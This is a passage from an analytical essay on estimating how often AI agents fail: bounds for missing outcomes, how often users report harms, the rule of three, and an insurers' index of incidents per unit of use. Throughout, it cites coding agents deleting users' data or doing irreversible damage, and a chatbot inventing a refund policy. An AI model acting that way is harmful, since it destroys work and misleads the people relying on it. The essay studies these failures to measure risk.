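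The assumption about reporting matters as much as the choice of measure. Some of the extra posts presumably appeared because agents misbehaved more often, so dividing by all of them may remove part of a real increase. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold. Dividing by those instead gives a 3.9-fold rise in failures, which is still less than the growth in commits or tokens. But users may also have learned to post better evidence, such as a full screenshot instead of just a complaint, which would raise the number of qualifying incidents even if the agents hadn't changed. The calculation also assumes that people who post on X increased their use of AI about as fast as everyone else.

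Growth in use could therefore explain the whole rise in failures. The X study is good evidence that more people were running into misbehaving agents by March, but it doesn't show that the agents had become more likely to misbehave.

### Bounds when some outcomes are missing

When researchers don't know how some sessions ended, they can still work out the lowest and highest failure rates that fit the data. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for studies with missing information. Suppose a company looks at 1,000 sessions and can tell how 800 ended. Eight of those 800 lost data. Between none and all of the other 200 may also have lost data, so the rate for the full 1,000 is between 0.8% and 20.8%.

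That range is wide because it allows for any rate of data loss in the missing sessions. A modest assumption narrows it considerably. If the missing sessions lost data at most five times as often as the others, no more than 10 of the 200 did, and the overall rate is between 0.8% and 1.8%. Readers who find this assumption too optimistic can recalculate the range with a higher multiple.

The same approach works for the public coding logs, which contain 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage and about 147 whose outcome is unclear from the conversation. The rate is between one in 1,900 sessions, if none of the 147 did such damage, and about one in 130, if all of them did. The true figure is probably much closer to one in 1,900, since most episodes with a known outcome did no damage at all, but the logs alone don't prove that.

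Bounds are much less useful for complaints. If users report 10 deletions in a million sessions, the rate is at least one in 100,000, but without an assumption about what share of deletions users report, it could be anything up to 100%. If they report between 1% and 20% of deletions, there were 50 to 1,000 deletions, and the rate is between one in 20,000 and one in 1,000.

### Estimating how often people report

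*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses reports to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others, such as qualified applicants whom a lender turns down. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system, and it works even when many people stay silent. On data about mortgages and vaccine side effects, it identified groups already known to fare worse, using a fraction of the data that researchers had originally needed.

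The same arithmetic can compare products. Suppose one coding agent accounts for 20% of all sessions but 35% of reported deletions. Its share of reports is then 1.75 times its share of sessions, but this may be because its users report more of their deletions. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per deletion as the average user, the agent's true deletion rate is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If they might file twice as many, the lower limit falls to 0.875 times the average, and the reports no longer show that the agent is worse than average.

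Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate the rate of harm itself, which requires two further numbers: how often people report a real harm, and how often they file a report when the harm didn't happen. In a simplified version of their formula,

*rate of harm = (reports per session − false reporting rate) ÷ (true reporting rate − false reporting rate)*

Suppose users report deleted data in 300 of a million sessions, or 0.03%. Suppose also that they report 20% of real deletions, and that in 0.01% of the other sessions they report a deletion by mistake, perhaps because they were looking in the wrong folder. The formula gives a rate of about one deletion in 1,000 sessions, with about 200 of the reports genuine and 100 mistaken. If users report only 2% of real deletions, the same 300 reports imply a rate of about one in 100.

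The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the reporting rates, which, as Dai and colleagues point out, can't be worked out from reports alone. A company could measure these rates by searching a random sample of its logs for deletions and checking how many of the affected users had complained. Outsiders could try something similar with the developers in the public logs, though 11 cases of lasting damage are too few to give a precise rate.

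The method also requires reports about a particular system and a good description of everyone who used it. Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude databases that collect one-off accidents from many systems, so the method would work much better with reports from a complaint button inside a coding agent than with the AI Incident Database.

### What it means if nothing has gone wrong

Running 500 sessions without losing any data doesn't show that the risk is negligible. Under the "rule of three" that statisticians use, if an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. For 500 sessions, that is about one in 170. A clean record of that length is therefore compatible with a risk of one session in 200, which would alarm most companies.

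If each session goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that *n* sessions in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* and is even lower when *p* is higher, so the rule uses 3/*n* as the upper limit on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean sessions, the limit is about one in 1,000. To show that the risk is below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million clean sessions.

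All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. If people notice only one failure in ten, 3,000 sessions with no reported failures provide only as much evidence as 300 thoroughly checked ones, and the limit is one in 100. The rule works fairly well for large deletions, because a user notices at once when a whole folder disappears, but it works badly for failures that take months to notice, like the oversized Azure database.

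An empty first summary from California would be even less informative, because the state doesn't collect the number of sessions, which is *n* in the formula.

The trials also have to be independent and typical. Three thousand sessions by one careful developer on one well-protected project show little about the risk for a beginner with access to a live database.

### An insurance index of incidents and use

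Insurers need to know whether the risk is rising. To find out, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sought an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their July report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, includes an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works.

The incident index is an average of four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
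- OpenAI's figures for notices it received and content it moderated under EU rules, and for material it reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children
- Anthropic's figures for accounts it banned and material it reported to the same centre
- 173 lawsuits involving this kind of AI, from a database at George Washington University

The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed by AI companies, and business spending on access to models. Business spending has double weight because the other series mostly reflect consumers. The company set each series to 1 in 2023 where it had data for that year, so the indices show growth rather than the number of incidents or users. It then divided the incident index by the usage index.

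From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.77-fold and the usage index 19.26-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell to 19.6% of its 2023 value. To test this result, the company removed one or two series at a time, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 combinations. With any single series removed, the ratio for 2025 was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 value.

This makes it unlikely that one odd series produced the result, but removing series can't correct a problem that most of them share. Trout and colleagues acknowledge several such problems. Volunteers and journalists may report a smaller share of incidents as AI becomes routine, and the researchers suspect that this effect heavily outweighs the extra attention AI now gets. If they are right, the ratio fell partly because reporting fell. The company figures may be biased the other way, because a company that spends more on detection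 finds more violations, and they also include harms that the companies prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on which cases lawyers think they can win, and the token counts include the AI answers that Google adds to its search results.

There are only three yearly data points, and several series have no figure for 2023. These gaps seem to affect the incident index in a way that simple averaging can't explain. Removing the AI Incident Database raises the index from 3.77 to 5.94, but removing one of four positive numbers from a simple average can raise it by at most a third, to about 5.0.

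The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues think better detection may hide a larger fall, which is possible, but this comparison provides no evidence for it.

The index also has little to do with the failures described so far. An account ban usually means a person misused the model, and many of the lawsuits are about copyright. Reported problems with AI have grown more slowly than its use, but the index can't show whether a coding agent is less likely to delete a database than it was in 2023.

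### A lower rate can come with more harm

Even if the index were perfect, the number of incidents would have risen nearly fourfold, because the rate fell to about a fifth while use grew about 19-fold. The claims that AI is getting safer and that it is doing more damage can therefore both be right, since the first is about the rate and the second is about the total.

The risk to one person can also rise while the failure rate per task falls. Codex's users tripled in early 2026 while its tokens rose fivefold, so the average user used about 1.7 times as many tokens as before. If the failure rate per token had dropped by 30% over the same period, the average user would still have faced about 17% more failures. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to base premiums on how much a company uses AI, not just on its revenue or headcount.

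Sessions are also getting longer, which makes rates per session harder to compare over time. By May 2026, about a quarter of the individual Codex users OpenAI sampled had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than eight hours. If an agent makes half as many mistakes per command but runs three times as many commands in a session, it makes 50% more mistakes per session. But a developer who replaces three short sessions with one long one gets half as many mistakes for the same work.

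### Why severity matters

A failure rate doesn't measure how severe each failure is. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in one session out of 2,000. If the folder holds only scratch files, the user loses a few minutes. But if companies ran one session on each of 2 million live systems, the same failure rate would leave 1,000 systems without data that customers depend on. Srivastava and Sah therefore multiply the chance of harm by its average severity to get an expected loss.

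Average severity is hard to estimate when a few cases cause most of the damage. Suppose 999 failures out of 1,000 cost $100 each and the other one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,100. But an insurer that has seen 100 failures has a 90% chance of having seen only $100 ones. If it based its premiums on those, it would set them at less than a tenth of the true cost.

Trout and colleagues warn that the worst cases are getting worse. Their examples begin with an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. Later ones include a solar company's 2025 lawsuit, which alleges that false statements in Google's AI search results lost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and the recent suits over deaths. These examples are weak evidence that a typical failure now does more harm, because the worst of 10,000 failures will usually be worse than the worst of 1,000 even if nothing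 else has changed. An insurer still has to pay for the worst case, whether failures have become more dangerous or just more numerous.
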